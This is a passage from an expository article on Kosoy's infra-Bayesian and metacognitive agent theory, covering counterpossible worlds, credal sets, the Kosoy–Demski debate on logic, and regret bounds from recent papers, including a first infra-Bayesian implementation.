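However, a third hypothesis, M, is that P1 and P2 give the same output on every input. M is only about programs, so the agent can investigate it without the box. In its spare time it makes up inputs, runs P1 on them, and looks for a fast program that gives the same results. It needs about 5,010 outputs of P1 to single out P2. At an hour each, these take 209 days on one computer, or three weeks on ten. H1 and M together imply H2, so the agent can now run P2 and answer the box in a second. With one computer, the whole process takes about nine months instead of nearly fourteen years.

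The agent never proves that P1 and P2 are equivalent. A program that differs from P1 on one input in a million would almost certainly pass all 5,010 tests. But if the test inputs resemble the numbers that the box displays, the agent would lose only about a dollar every million days by relying on that program, so an agent that cares about reward can accept the risk.

These figures cover only the data, not the work of finding a program that fits it. Running every 50-bit program for an hour would take about $10^{15}$ hours, and checking every 5,000-bit program is infeasible. Kosoy's argument shows that an agent can replace observations of the world with computation, but the process is practical only if the hypothesis class has enough structure for the agent to find good candidates without trying every program.

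Kosoy thought that one could plausibly turn the story into a rigorous criterion with separate budgets for two kinds of data. A physical sample is an observation of the outside world, and a mathematical sample is the output of a program. Take any physical hypothesis $H$ and any purely mathematical hypothesis $M$ that are both true. The agent should learn to exploit the two together once it has enough physical samples for the complexity of $H$ and enough mathematical samples for the complexity of $M$. Complexity here means how little prior probability $p$ the hypothesis has. In the example of the box, the numbers of samples are roughly

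$$n_{\text{physical}}\approx\log_2\frac{1}{p(H)},\qquad n_{\text{mathematical}}\approx\log_2\frac{1}{p(M)},$$

with $p(H)=2^{-50}$ for H1 and $p(M)=2^{-5000}$. Kosoy's criterion doesn't specify a formula, and a weaker version could allow the agent many more samples of each kind. An ordinary learner has no mathematical samples, so it has to learn everything from the box.

### Demski's case for logic

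Kosoy had said that one can judge hypotheses by their predictions, without considering logic. Demski asks why predictions should matter if the agent's only goal is reward, since a learner could ignore them and keep the strategies that have earned the most. Yet prediction seems to be an important part of intelligence. It provides plenty of feedback, even to an agent that is only watching, and hypotheses that predict well tend to be useful for choosing actions.

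Demski suggests that logic can help in the same way. An agent can practise on problems it makes up, such as mathematical puzzles or imaginary games, and so learn a great deal about a situation before observing one like it. Demski suspects that an agent that picks up chess quickly has been learning from hypothetical games. Once the agent understands the rules, its progress should depend on how long it can think, not on how many real games it has played.

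Kosoy wanted to know exactly what advantage an agent gets from making up puzzles. Kosoy usually judges agents by whether they achieve low regret, and prediction helps them do so. To prove regret bounds, Kosoy uses algorithms based on posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Kosoy was not convinced that logic is connected to reward in a comparable way, but would have been "very interested in being proved wrong".

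Kosoy also rejected theorem-proving as a mechanism. The agent can run any program for only a short time, and proofs would be a way to learn about programs that take longer. Kosoy didn't believe that this would lead to any tractable method that couldn't be replaced by a simpler one without logic. Demski answered that he instead had in mind an agent that tests ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then applies the successful ones to programs it can't. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit, but saw no need to study it using formal logic.

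Kosoy tried to realise Demski's idea of reasoning before observing with the example of P1 and P2. The example meets Kosoy's own demand to identify what the agent gains, which is more reward from fewer physical samples. But it covers only part of what Demski wanted. The agent can run P1, though slowly, so it can check its guesses about P1 directly. For a program that would take a thousand years to run, it would have to extrapolate from easier cases. An agent that had studied P1 before seeing the box could also start earning after 60 days, but the example doesn't explain why it would have picked P1 out of $2^{50}$ programs.

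Demski accepted that Turing reinforcement learning captures some of the benefit of learning about the world by learning about computations. He also agreed that an agent needs experience to work out the rules of chess, though he thought it might need far less for this than for learning to play well. Kosoy conceded that the bottleneck is sometimes computation rather than data. Demski attributed the remaining disagreement to their different aims. He said Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted algorithms that keep it low, while he himself was still looking for a notion of regret that captures what he wanted to understand. Kosoy rejected this description and claimed to be doing both.

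### When running a program is a mistake

They also discussed a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", in which an agent with a powerful computer faces a predictor with a weak one. Kosoy's version is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In each round the predictor sees the agent's internal state, simulates the agent, and makes the move it expects the agent to make. The simulation works unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor can do, in which case suppose the predictor defects.

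An agent that uses its computing power to work out the predictor's move therefore makes itself unpredictable, and gets at most $1. But an agent can learn the partial hypothesis that if it runs no expensive programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates. This hypothesis guarantees $3 a round. If there is no way to exploit the predictor, the agent can't do better, and Kosoy expects it to settle on cooperating. The agent might also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on the agent's state. That hypothesis is more detailed but guarantees only $1, because it doesn't predict what state the agent will be in.

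To learn the useful hypothesis, the agent must allow that running a program might affect the outside world in ways that don't depend on the program's output. Kosoy considers this more realistic than assuming that the computer is sealed off, although it complicates the agent's prior.

Demski wanted the agent to do well even in the first round, or in a game it plays only once. Kosoy replied that the agent has to learn that the predictor is accurate, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and must care enough about the future for this learning to be worthwhile. Demski suggested that the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time on randomly chosen, smaller versions of the game, and might discover in time that it does better by being predictable. An agent with an envelope could run these practice games, but it would need to know what to simulate. Demski assumed that the agent and the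 predictor have each other's source code. Kosoy's agent starts in ignorance, so without that code it would first have to learn from real games how the predictor behaves.

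## How can one belief cover both programs and the outside world?

An agent that suspects the water in the harbour follows a certain tide program needs beliefs about both the program and the harbour, and it has to keep those beliefs connected.

### Counterpossible worlds

Kosoy begins with the set $\Gamma$ of counterpossible worlds. Each world assigns an output to every program. The assignment may be mathematically false, but the agent has not yet ruled it out. In the simplest version, every program returns a single bit, so a world is an infinite table of zeros and ones. In another version, a world records which pairs of programs are equivalent instead of what each program returns.

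The designer can leave out tables that break certain rules, such as the rule that renaming a variable doesn't change a program's output. Kosoy calls the remaining tables "weakly consistent". The rules have to be weak enough for the agent to learn in a reasonable time, so they can't single out the true table.

Some programs never finish, and no general method can determine which ones. In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked how the theory deals with them. Kosoy answered that each world can assign them output bits anyway. The agent will never see evidence for or against these bits, so inventing them does no harm.

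Suppose there are only three programs. A is slow and returns 1 if the harbour will be deep enough for the boat at noon tomorrow. B is fast, and the agent knows that it is equivalent to A. C is slow and returns 1 if the harbour will be deep enough at noon the day after tomorrow. There are eight possible tables of outputs for the three programs, but A and B have the same output in only four of them. Suppose also that the agent considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each program, and has learned that the answers for consecutive days agree nine times in ten.

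| A | B | C | Probability before running B | Probability after B returns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% | 90% |

The agent runs B and observes 1, which eliminates the two worlds where B returns 0. It is then certain that A returns 1, and its probability that C returns 1 rises from 50% to 90%, although it has run neither A nor C. This is ordinary Bayesian conditioning, which is possible because the agent isn't logically omniscient.

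### Connecting the programs to the harbour

The agent also needs to know what to expect outside in each counterpossible world. Let $\Theta(y)$ be the probability it gives to world $y$, and let $\mu_y^\pi(h)$ be the probability of the history $h$ if $y$ is true and the agent follows the policy $\pi$. The joint belief is then

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(y,h)=\Theta(y)\,\mu_y^{\pi}(h).$$

If the tide program is right about the harbour 95% of the time, running B raises the probability of deep water tomorrow from 50% to 95%. An agent can also learn about the programs by observing the harbour. If it has run nothing but sees the boat floating at noon tomorrow, it can assign a probability of 95% to A returning 1 and 86% to C returning 1.

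Kosoy told Filan that beliefs about programs and beliefs about the physical world have to be "entangled", meaning statistically dependent, or the theory won't work. Even reading a result requires this, because a number on a screen is a physical event that the agent has to believe matches the program's output. The prior can include hypotheses with many different connections, or none, and the agent's observations favour some over others, so the designer doesn't have to specify every connection.

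### Putting the prior in quotation marks

The tide hypothesis connects one program to one part of the world. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers putting all of the agent's beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The agent then has a single simple hypothesis, that a specified program M sampled the world. For example, M might generate a random program from coin tosses, then run it to produce everything that happens. AIXI uses roughly this prior.

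Nobody can run this M reliably, because M depends on the outputs of other programs, some of which never finish. But a counterpossible world lists an output for every program, so M can look up those outputs there. Each world $y$ therefore turns M into a definite probability distribution over environments. Averaging these distributions, weighted by $\Theta(y)$, gives the agent's overall belief about the outside world.

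Suppose M tosses a single coin. On heads the harbour follows tide program A, and on tails it follows a rival program, D. M gives deep water a probability of 100% in a counterpossible world where both programs return 1, and 50% in one where only one of them does. An ordinary Bayesian whose prior is M should already know which case is true. An agent with a quoted prior knows only that its prior is "whatever M generates", and has to run A and D to find out what that is. Even then, it doesn't know how the coin landed, and can learn about that only from the harbour. If the hypothesis is instead that the world follows one deterministic program P, there is no coin, and all doubt about the world is doubt about P's outputs.

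An agent can therefore describe any computable world exactly, even one whose program it could never run. But no program can generate the true table of outputs. Suppose some program T always finished and gave the right output for every program that halts. Then a program Q could run T on Q's own text and return the opposite bit. Since T always finishes, Q halts, and T gives the wrong output for it.

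A quoted prior therefore moves the non-realizable part of the problem from the environment to the table of outputs. This helps in some respects, because the table is the same in every environment and the agent can find many of its entries by running programs. But no computable hypothesis fits the whole table, so the agent has to use hypotheses that are correct about some programs and leave the rest unspecified. Planning well with a quoted prior is a separate problem, even when the description is exact.

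### One distribution or many?

A single probability distribution has to give a probability to every output, so it can't leave any probability unspecified. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy discusses a sequence of bits in which the agent understands the even-numbered bits but has no good hypothesis about the odd-numbered ones. Suppose the bits are the outputs of a numbered list of programs. 60% of the even-numbered programs return 1, 90% of the odd-numbered programs return 0, and there is no other pattern the agent could find.

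A Bayesian agent considers two hypotheses. E is right about the even-numbered programs and, for want of anything better, gives every odd-numbered program a 50% chance of returning 1. O is right about the odd-numbered programs but gives the even-numbered ones a 50% chance. For each pair of programs that the agent runs, one even and one odd, the logarithm of the odds moves towards O by an average of

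$$0.37-0.02=0.35 .$$

The 0.37 is O's advantage on the odd-numbered program, and the 0.02 is E's advantage on the even-numbered one. After a hundred pairs, the agent is practically certain of O. Suppose it is then offered tickets that cost $1.10 and pay $2 if a new even-numbered program returns 1. The agent values each ticket at $1.00 and declines. Each is actually worth $1.20, so the agent forgoes an expected ten cents each time, even though its initial hypotheses included E, which is right about these programs.

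The corresponding credal set contains every distribution in which an even-numbered program returns 1 with probability 60%, whatever the odd-numbered ones do. The true distribution is in this set. Even in the worst case, a ticket is worth $1.20, so an agent that has learned this hypothesis buys one. Kosoy argues that, for credal sets in general, if the truth lies anywhere in the set, the agent gets at least the expected reward that the set guarantees.

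For a metacognitive agent, an infra-Bayesian law has to cover both programs and histories, so it maps each policy to a credal set over pairs consisting of a counterpossible world and a history. If the joint belief is a single probability distribution, it can always be split into a belief about programs and a belief about the environment given the programs' outputs. Kosoy notes that no theorem guarantees this for credal sets, so the theory has to start from the joint belief.

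A Bayesian would answer that the prior contained too few hypotheses. In the example, adding a third hypothesis that is right about both kinds of program would solve the problem, and so would learning about the two kinds separately. This answer is less convincing for the full table, since no computable hypothesis is right about every program, but a Bayesian may not need one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* itself cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, under which a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict part of a sequence if that part follows a deterministic, computable rule, even if the rest is uncomputable. In 2023, Kosoy listed as open whether this result extends to parts that are only statistically regular, like the 60% here, and to versions of the method with limited computing resources. The Bayesian answer is therefore strongest for an agent with unlimited computing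 resources, which nobody can build.

Another Bayesian suggestion is to average over the credal set and use the resulting distribution. Kosoy replies that it isn't clear how to average over an infinite-dimensional set, and that the average would still be just another Bayesian prior. The usual guarantees for such a prior require that any event to which it gives probability zero also has probability zero under the true process. A prior that treats the odd-numbered outputs as fair coin tosses fails this requirement, because it gives probability zero to 90% of them being 0 in the long run, which is what happens.

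A Bayesian can also object that worst-case reasoning is too cautious. If an agent's credal set allows every probability from 0 to 1, it values the ticket on pi at minus one dollar and turns it down, while a Bayesian buys it. The objection applies to agents that know nothing about the digits. A credal set can be as narrow as a single distribution, and an agent that has computed many digits of pi can learn the hypothesis that about a tenth of them are 7s. An infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore depends on what it can learn about programs and on whether its hypothesis class includes the useful regularities.

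### Changing one's mind without looking

When the agent runs B, its probability of deep water jumps from 50% to 95%, although it has observed nothing new in the harbour. Someone who could see only its opinions about the harbour would not know why they had changed. Radical probabilism holds that such changes can be rational. For example, a person may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer opinion, without being able to name any evidence for it. Demski wanted to combine this view with infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy replied that Turing reinforcement learning was the way to do so.

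Demski objected that Kosoy's agent would still revise its beliefs by a fixed rule, whereas radical probabilism allows other kinds of change. Kosoy answered that a radical change of belief is equivalent to conditioning on secret evidence. For this agent, the secret evidence about "physics" comes from "mathematics", meaning the programs it has run.

Demski agreed that one can see it this way, but wanted a theory that doesn't have to specify the source of the evidence. Logical induction has this advantage, because it only requires that no efficient trader can exploit the changing prices. Kosoy didn't see why an agent should worry about trades that nobody in its environment can offer.

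Demski then asked whether Kosoy's agent could imitate any reasoner of the kind he had in mind by running it as a program and trusting its output. Kosoy was "pretty sure" it could. But an agent that treated all its hypotheses as black boxes would need too much data and computation, so Kosoy suggested using black-box programs as components of hypotheses that also have some visible structure.

### Does mathematics run out of patterns?

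An agent can keep running new programs forever, and because no program generates the true table, some outputs will always be new to it. Kosoy wondered whether these new facts would keep revealing patterns or would eventually be just noise. More precisely, Kosoy asked whether an algorithm can work out the result of any computation with the help of a single infinite sequence that is Martin-Löf random, the standard term for a sequence that passes every computable statistical test. If so, the algorithm contains all the structure and the rest is random.

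Kosoy's first answer was yes, because of a number called Chaitin's constant. Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time, with each bit decided by a coin toss. Chaitin's constant is the probability that the computer eventually halts,

$$\Omega=\sum_{p\ \text{halts}}2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. The binary digits of $\Omega$ are Martin-Löf random, and they also contain the answer to every question about whether a program halts.

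Suppose the first three binary digits of $\Omega$ are 101, so that $\Omega$ lies between 0.625 and 0.75. We run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-n}$ to a total whenever a program of length $n$ halts. Once the total reaches 0.625, any program of at most three bits that is still running will run forever, because halting would add at least 1/8 and push the total above $\Omega$. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017) describes $\Omega$ as a compressed table of which programs halt, since its first $n$ digits settle a number of cases that grows exponentially with $n$. For one computer, the first 7,780 digits are enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time, though extracting the answer would take unrealistically long. Any formal system can determine only finitely many digits of $\Omega$.

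Kosoy later corrected the argument, because the method is guaranteed to finish only if it has the right constant. If the three digits were 111 instead, the method would never finish, because the total would never reach 0.875. Replacing $\Omega$ with another random sequence therefore doesn't generally produce a table of outputs.

The theory of logical depth, introduced by Charles Bennett, shows how much this matters. *Relativized depth* (2021) presents it as a way to separate useful, organised information from random noise and trivial information. Let $K(X{\upharpoonright}n)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence $X$, and let $K^t(X{\upharpoonright}n)$ be the length of the shortest one that does so within a time limit $t$. The sequence is deep if, for every computable time limit $t$,

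$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\big(K^{t}(X{\upharpoonright}n)-K(X{\upharpoonright}n)\big)=\infty .$$

Deep sequences have short descriptions, but these take too long to unpack. The table of which programs halt is deep, and Martin-Löf random sequences are not. By a theorem called the slow growth law, an algorithm that finishes on every possible input sequence can't turn a sequence that isn't deep into a deep one. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) explains that Bennett also defined a weaker kind of depth, which requires only that no such algorithm can produce the sequence from a random one. So if Kosoy's algorithm has to finish on every sequence it could receive, the answer changes from yes to no.

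Neither answer accounts for how long the algorithm runs, which is what matters for a bounded agent. Kosoy therefore also asked whether a fast algorithm could succeed with a sequence that only looks random to fast programs. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) defines a version of depth for polynomial-time computation and proves a slow growth law for it. *Feasible Depth* does the same for finite-state machines. Both papers show that deep sequences exist in their sense, but neither answers Kosoy's question about the outputs of programs.

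### Three attempts at a richness condition

Kosoy came to suspect that the question needed something other than a random sequence, perhaps credal sets, and later used credal sets to state a condition for mathematics to be infinitely rich. In this formulation, a hypothesis is a credal set over $\Gamma$, written in a fixed language such as that of automata (simple machines that read symbols and change state). The hypothesis is true if the real table of outputs looks, to a bounded observer, like a sample from one of the distributions in the set. A refinement of a hypothesis is a smaller credal set inside it, so it rules out more.

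In Kosoy's first attempt, mathematics is rich if every true hypothesis has a true refinement that settles at least one more bit. This is true, but only because one can add the output of one more program to any hypothesis, which is memorising rather than discovering a pattern.

Kosoy then considered requiring the refinement to settle infinitely many more bits. This is an interesting requirement for ordinary sequences. For example, a sequence could be made up of infinitely many groups, with all the bits in a group equal (bits 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on form one group, bits 2, 6, 10 and so on another, and bits 4, 12, 20 and so on a third), but with no program able to compute the value of every group. Each group is a simple pattern that settles infinitely many bits, and there is always another group to learn. With programs, however, an agent can meet the requirement by memorising. Infinitely many programs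 have the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, return 0, otherwise do something else", and an agent that recognises this form can predict all of them once it has memorised that 2 + 2 = 4.

The third version requires every true hypothesis $\Theta$ to have a true refinement $\Xi$ that goes beyond anything the agent could get from $\Theta$ by conditioning on finitely many observations. Conditioning can mean keeping only the distributions in $\Theta$ that give an observation at least some probability $p$, or updating every distribution in $\Theta$ on it, provided none of them gives it probability zero. The programs about 2 + 2 no longer count, because $\Theta$ can already include the rule that connects them, and a single observation then determines all their outputs. But if $\Theta$ leaves the outputs of the short slow program P1 and the long fast program P2 completely open, no finite number of runs can turn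 $\Theta$ into the hypothesis that they agree on every input, since they might differ on the next input. Kosoy thinks it "very probable" that the real table of outputs satisfies the third version, but hasn't proved it.

If the condition fails, there is a true hypothesis that, once learned, lets the agent get every further pattern just by running finitely many programs and conditioning on the results. The agent would then no longer need to do general research into programs. It would run them only when it needed a particular output, such as the digit on a ticket.

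If the condition holds, the agent never reaches that point. There is always another true pattern that it can find only by considering a new hypothesis, as it did when it guessed that P1 and P2 were equivalent. A learning guarantee for the whole hypothesis class would mean that the agent eventually does as well as each such pattern allows, though complicated patterns could take much longer. But the condition concerns only what is true of programs, and a new pattern may not affect the agent's reward. An agent that only sails in and out of one harbour might learn all it needs from a single tide program.

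## What guarantee would such an agent have, and has it been proved?

Kosoy wants a regret bound for metacognitive agents, meaning that whenever a hypothesis about programs and the outside world is true, the agent should eventually get about as much reward as that hypothesis guarantees. Nobody has published such a bound. Proofs exist for infra-Bayesian agents that have no computer to query, and a theory of metacognitive agents would have to build on those proofs.

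### Bounds for agents without a computer

Because infra-Bayesian agents judge policies by their worst case, their regret compares the reward they earn with the best guaranteed value.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies slot machines where each hypothesis assigns every lever a credal set over outcomes. At each pull, nature may draw the outcome from any distribution in the set, and may take all previous events into account. In one example, only one of three possible outcomes pays, with a reward of 1. Each lever fixes one combination of the three probabilities and leaves the rest open. The best lever fixes the probability of the paying outcome at 1/3, but with a worse lever, nature can push it lower. The agent doesn't know which lever is best, and its regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of 1/3 per pull.

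Kosoy's algorithm picks the most promising remaining hypothesis and pulls the lever that is best under it. It keeps pulling that lever until the average outcome rules out a large part of the remaining hypotheses, then chooses again. The agent earns the reward it expected if the chosen hypothesis is true, and otherwise learns from the outcomes. After $N$ pulls, the total regret is at most of order $\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many pulls make the bound on average regret about ten times smaller. The bound can hold even with infinitely many levers, because it depends on the number of parameters needed to describe the hypotheses.

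The proof requires each hypothesis to consist of linear equations about the average outcome. Kosoy reports that inequalities, such as "this lever pays at least 0.7 on average", often lead to poor regret bounds in this setting.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, developed a much more general theory. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent chooses an action $a$, receives an observation $o$ and calculates its reward $r(a,o)$, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action, and $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of that action. The regret of an algorithm $\pi$ is

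$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all the ways that nature could behave without violating $M$. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the best of their guarantees.

The difficulty of a learning problem depends on whether the agent can find out what it needs to know without giving up much reward. Appel and Kosoy measure this with a "decision-estimation coefficient", adapted from earlier work on ordinary probabilistic hypotheses. Let $\bar M$ be the agent's current forecast of what each action would lead to. The coefficient is

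$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^M-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The agent draws its action $a$ from the distribution $p$, and an opponent assigns weights $\mu$ that sum to at most 1 to the hypotheses $M$ in the class $\mathcal H$. $D$ measures how far the forecast is from what $M$ allows, and is zero if $M(a)$ contains the forecast. The coefficient is therefore the reward that the agent could be missing under hypotheses that it could hardly distinguish from its forecast through its own actions.

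For example, suppose that passing always gives a reward of 0.6, while pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.9. The agent's forecast is 0.3. If it always passes, it can never find out whether the probability is actually 0.9, in which case it would be missing 0.3 a round. Over 10,000 rounds with these two hypotheses, minimising the coefficient makes the agent pull the lever about 7% of the time. If the forecast stays at 0.3, the evidence against 0.9 passes the algorithm's threshold after about 700 rounds. The agent then stops pulling the lever, having pulled it about 50 times and lost a total reward of roughly 15.

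The forecasts come from a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the hypothesis is true and the forecast contradicts it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when forecasts overestimate the reward. Without the pessimist, a forecast could agree with a true hypothesis and still mislead the agent. For example, if the hypothesis is that a lever gives a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor's wealth can exceed that total, which limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong.

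Write $\beta$ for the limit on the total forecasting error and $\alpha$ for the limit on the total reward promised in excess, each of which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, Appel and Kosoy prove that

$$\mathrm{Reg}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the coefficient for the worst possible forecast. For a finite class, $\beta=\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$. With a thousand hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=1/10{,}000$, $\beta$ is about 17 and $\alpha$ is about 600. A million hypotheses would only raise $\beta$ to about 24.

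The amount of computation grows much faster. In Kosoy's example of the box that follows a short slow program, that program was one of $2^{50}$ candidates. $\beta$ would be only about 45, but the market would need around $10^{15}$ bettors and would have to compute what each bettor's hypothesis predicts. Appel and Kosoy say that they don't address computational efficiency.

They also show that the coefficient determines which problems are learnable at a reasonable rate. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep its regret below $T^c$ for any fixed $c < 1$. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the forecasting errors are manageable, their algorithm can do so for some $c < 1$. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. For a coefficient that shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, they are of order $T^{3/4}$ and $T^{1/2}$ respectively.

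One application is to robust Markov decision processes, where nature chooses the distribution of the next state from a credal set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ here is an open question. The environment resets after every episode, so a mistake affects only the episode in which the agent makes it.

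### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The agent has no external computer and handles only stateless problems, in which its actions don't change the situation it faces in the next round.

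The agent's belief is a finite list of pairs, each with a weighted probability distribution $\lambda\mu$ and a constant $b$. The value of a policy under one pair is its expected reward times $\lambda$, plus $b$. The agent finds each candidate policy's lowest value over all the pairs, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. The constant keeps the agent from abandoning a good plan halfway. Suppose an observation rules out a branch that had a probability of one half and would have brought a reward of 0.8. The agent adds 0.4 to $b$, then rescales the whole belief. The agent only has to store the corners of the credal set, because no other points affect the worst case.

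When the list contains a single pair, the agent should behave like a Bayesian, and the two agents got identical results in four slot-machine environments. In another experiment, one lever paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the lever with the higher minimum, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of a payout. Some Bayesian agents chose the other lever and risked a chance of only 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues had given those agents priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed range, and they acknowledge that with a uniform prior the agents would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

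The agent also played Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second box. The closed box held $10 or nothing, and the second box held $1. The agent played optimally, taking only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

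The most informative experiment had two levers that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. When 99% of the worlds were risky, it had a median regret of 9.6 and a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward, and correctly believed that 99% of worlds were risky, had identical results. One that believed only 1% were risky had a median regret of 610 and a catastrophe in 65% of runs.

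When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the median regret was 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior and 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Judging by the regret figures, each run lasted 100 rounds, so the infra-Bayesian agent must have pulled the worse lever almost every time. The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent only if the designer has no reliable idea of how common risky worlds are.

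Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds remain linear, so the average regret per round doesn't fall to zero. The implementation shows that an agent can compute with these beliefs in small problems but doesn't demonstrate the $\sqrt T$ bounds.

### Metalaws

None of these agents can ask what a program outputs. For agents that can, Kosoy uses metalaws, the kind of law that covers counterpossible worlds $\Gamma$ as well as histories:

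$$\Lambda:\Pi\to\Box\big(\Gamma\times(A\times O)^{\omega}\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies, $(A\times O)^\omega$ is the set of infinite histories, and $\Box$ stands for credal sets. The histories include queries and their outputs, so a policy also determines which programs the agent runs.

An outside observer, who regards the core and the envelope as one agent, might want to state the guarantee as an ordinary law about the outside world. Kosoy considers two natural ways to turn a metalaw into such a law.

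One way is to ignore computation by deleting the table of program outputs, the queries and their results from every distribution in the credal set. The resulting law, which Kosoy writes as $\Lambda_?$, describes what the agent can expect of the outside world when it knows nothing about programs. Learning $\Lambda_?$ is usually no harder than learning $\Lambda$, but the guarantee is much weaker, because a policy that queries the envelope can often secure more reward than any policy that doesn't.

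The other way is to assume that the agent knows every output. Let $\tau^*$ be the true table. One keeps the distributions in the credal set that give $\tau^*$ the highest probability, conditions them on $\tau^*$, and deletes the queries and results. Kosoy writes the resulting law as $\Lambda_!$. The best policy for $\Lambda_!$ can depend on the output of any program, however long it takes to run. An agent with limited computing power usually can't achieve low regret against such a policy, and Kosoy remarks that requiring it leads back to agents like AIXI.

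### A game with one bit per round

A simple game shows how much the three standards differ. In each round, a box displays a new program whose output is a single bit. Guessing the bit correctly pays 1, guessing wrongly 0, and passing 0.6. The agent can first run the program on its computer, which costs 0.1. Suppose the agent can read this cost on an electricity meter, so that it counts as part of the external history.

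The agent knows the rules but nothing about the programs, so its credal set includes every possible distribution over tables of outputs. Under every distribution, the computer reports the bit that the table lists for the program, and the box pays according to the same bit.

Without queries, an agent that always guesses 0 earns nothing in the worst case, because every program might return 1. Guessing by coin toss earns 0.5 on average whatever the bits are. Passing earns 0.6, so that is the guaranteed value under $\Lambda_?$. An agent that runs each program and copies the result earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in every counterpossible world, which is the guaranteed value under $\Lambda$. An omniscient agent doesn't need the computer and earns 1, the value under $\Lambda_!$. A Bayesian who considers 0 and 1 equally likely would calculate the same three values, so the example doesn't depend on worst-case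 reasoning.

Over a thousand rounds, an agent that always passes earns 600, one that always queries earns 900, and an omniscient one earns 1,000. Measured against $\Lambda_?$, the agent that always passes has no regret, although it could have earned 300 more by using its computer. Measured against $\Lambda_!$, the agent that always queries has a regret of 100 per thousand rounds, however long it plays. If the programs are always new and show no pattern, it cannot reduce this. Measured against the metalaw itself, always passing has a regret of 300 and always querying has none.

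The values change if the programs may take too long to run. A query then carries a penalty of 0.1 and may reveal only that the program didn't finish.

| What is true of the programs | Ignoring computation | Metalaw | Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finish in time | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| None finish in time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Half finish in time, but the agent can't tell which | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
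| None finish in time, but a known fast program returns the same bit 95% of the time | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1 |

If no program finishes, running one and then passing earns only 0.5, so the agent should pass at once and earn 0.6. The omniscient value is still 1, so the shortfall grows from 0.1 to 0.4 a round. Under the metalaw, this isn't the agent's fault, because it had no way of finding out what it didn't know. If half of the programs finish, the agent earns 0.9 when one does and 0.5 when one doesn't, an average of 0.7. Querying is worthwhile as long as more than a quarter of the programs finish.

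In the last case, the agent has studied the short slow program and found a fast equivalent. It runs the fast program and copies its bit, earning 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. The computer and the box are the same as in the second case, so the extra 0.25 a round comes from knowing that the two programs are equivalent. The agent can earn it only if its hypothesis class contains that fact and it has time to learn it.

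### Could the existing bounds be enough?

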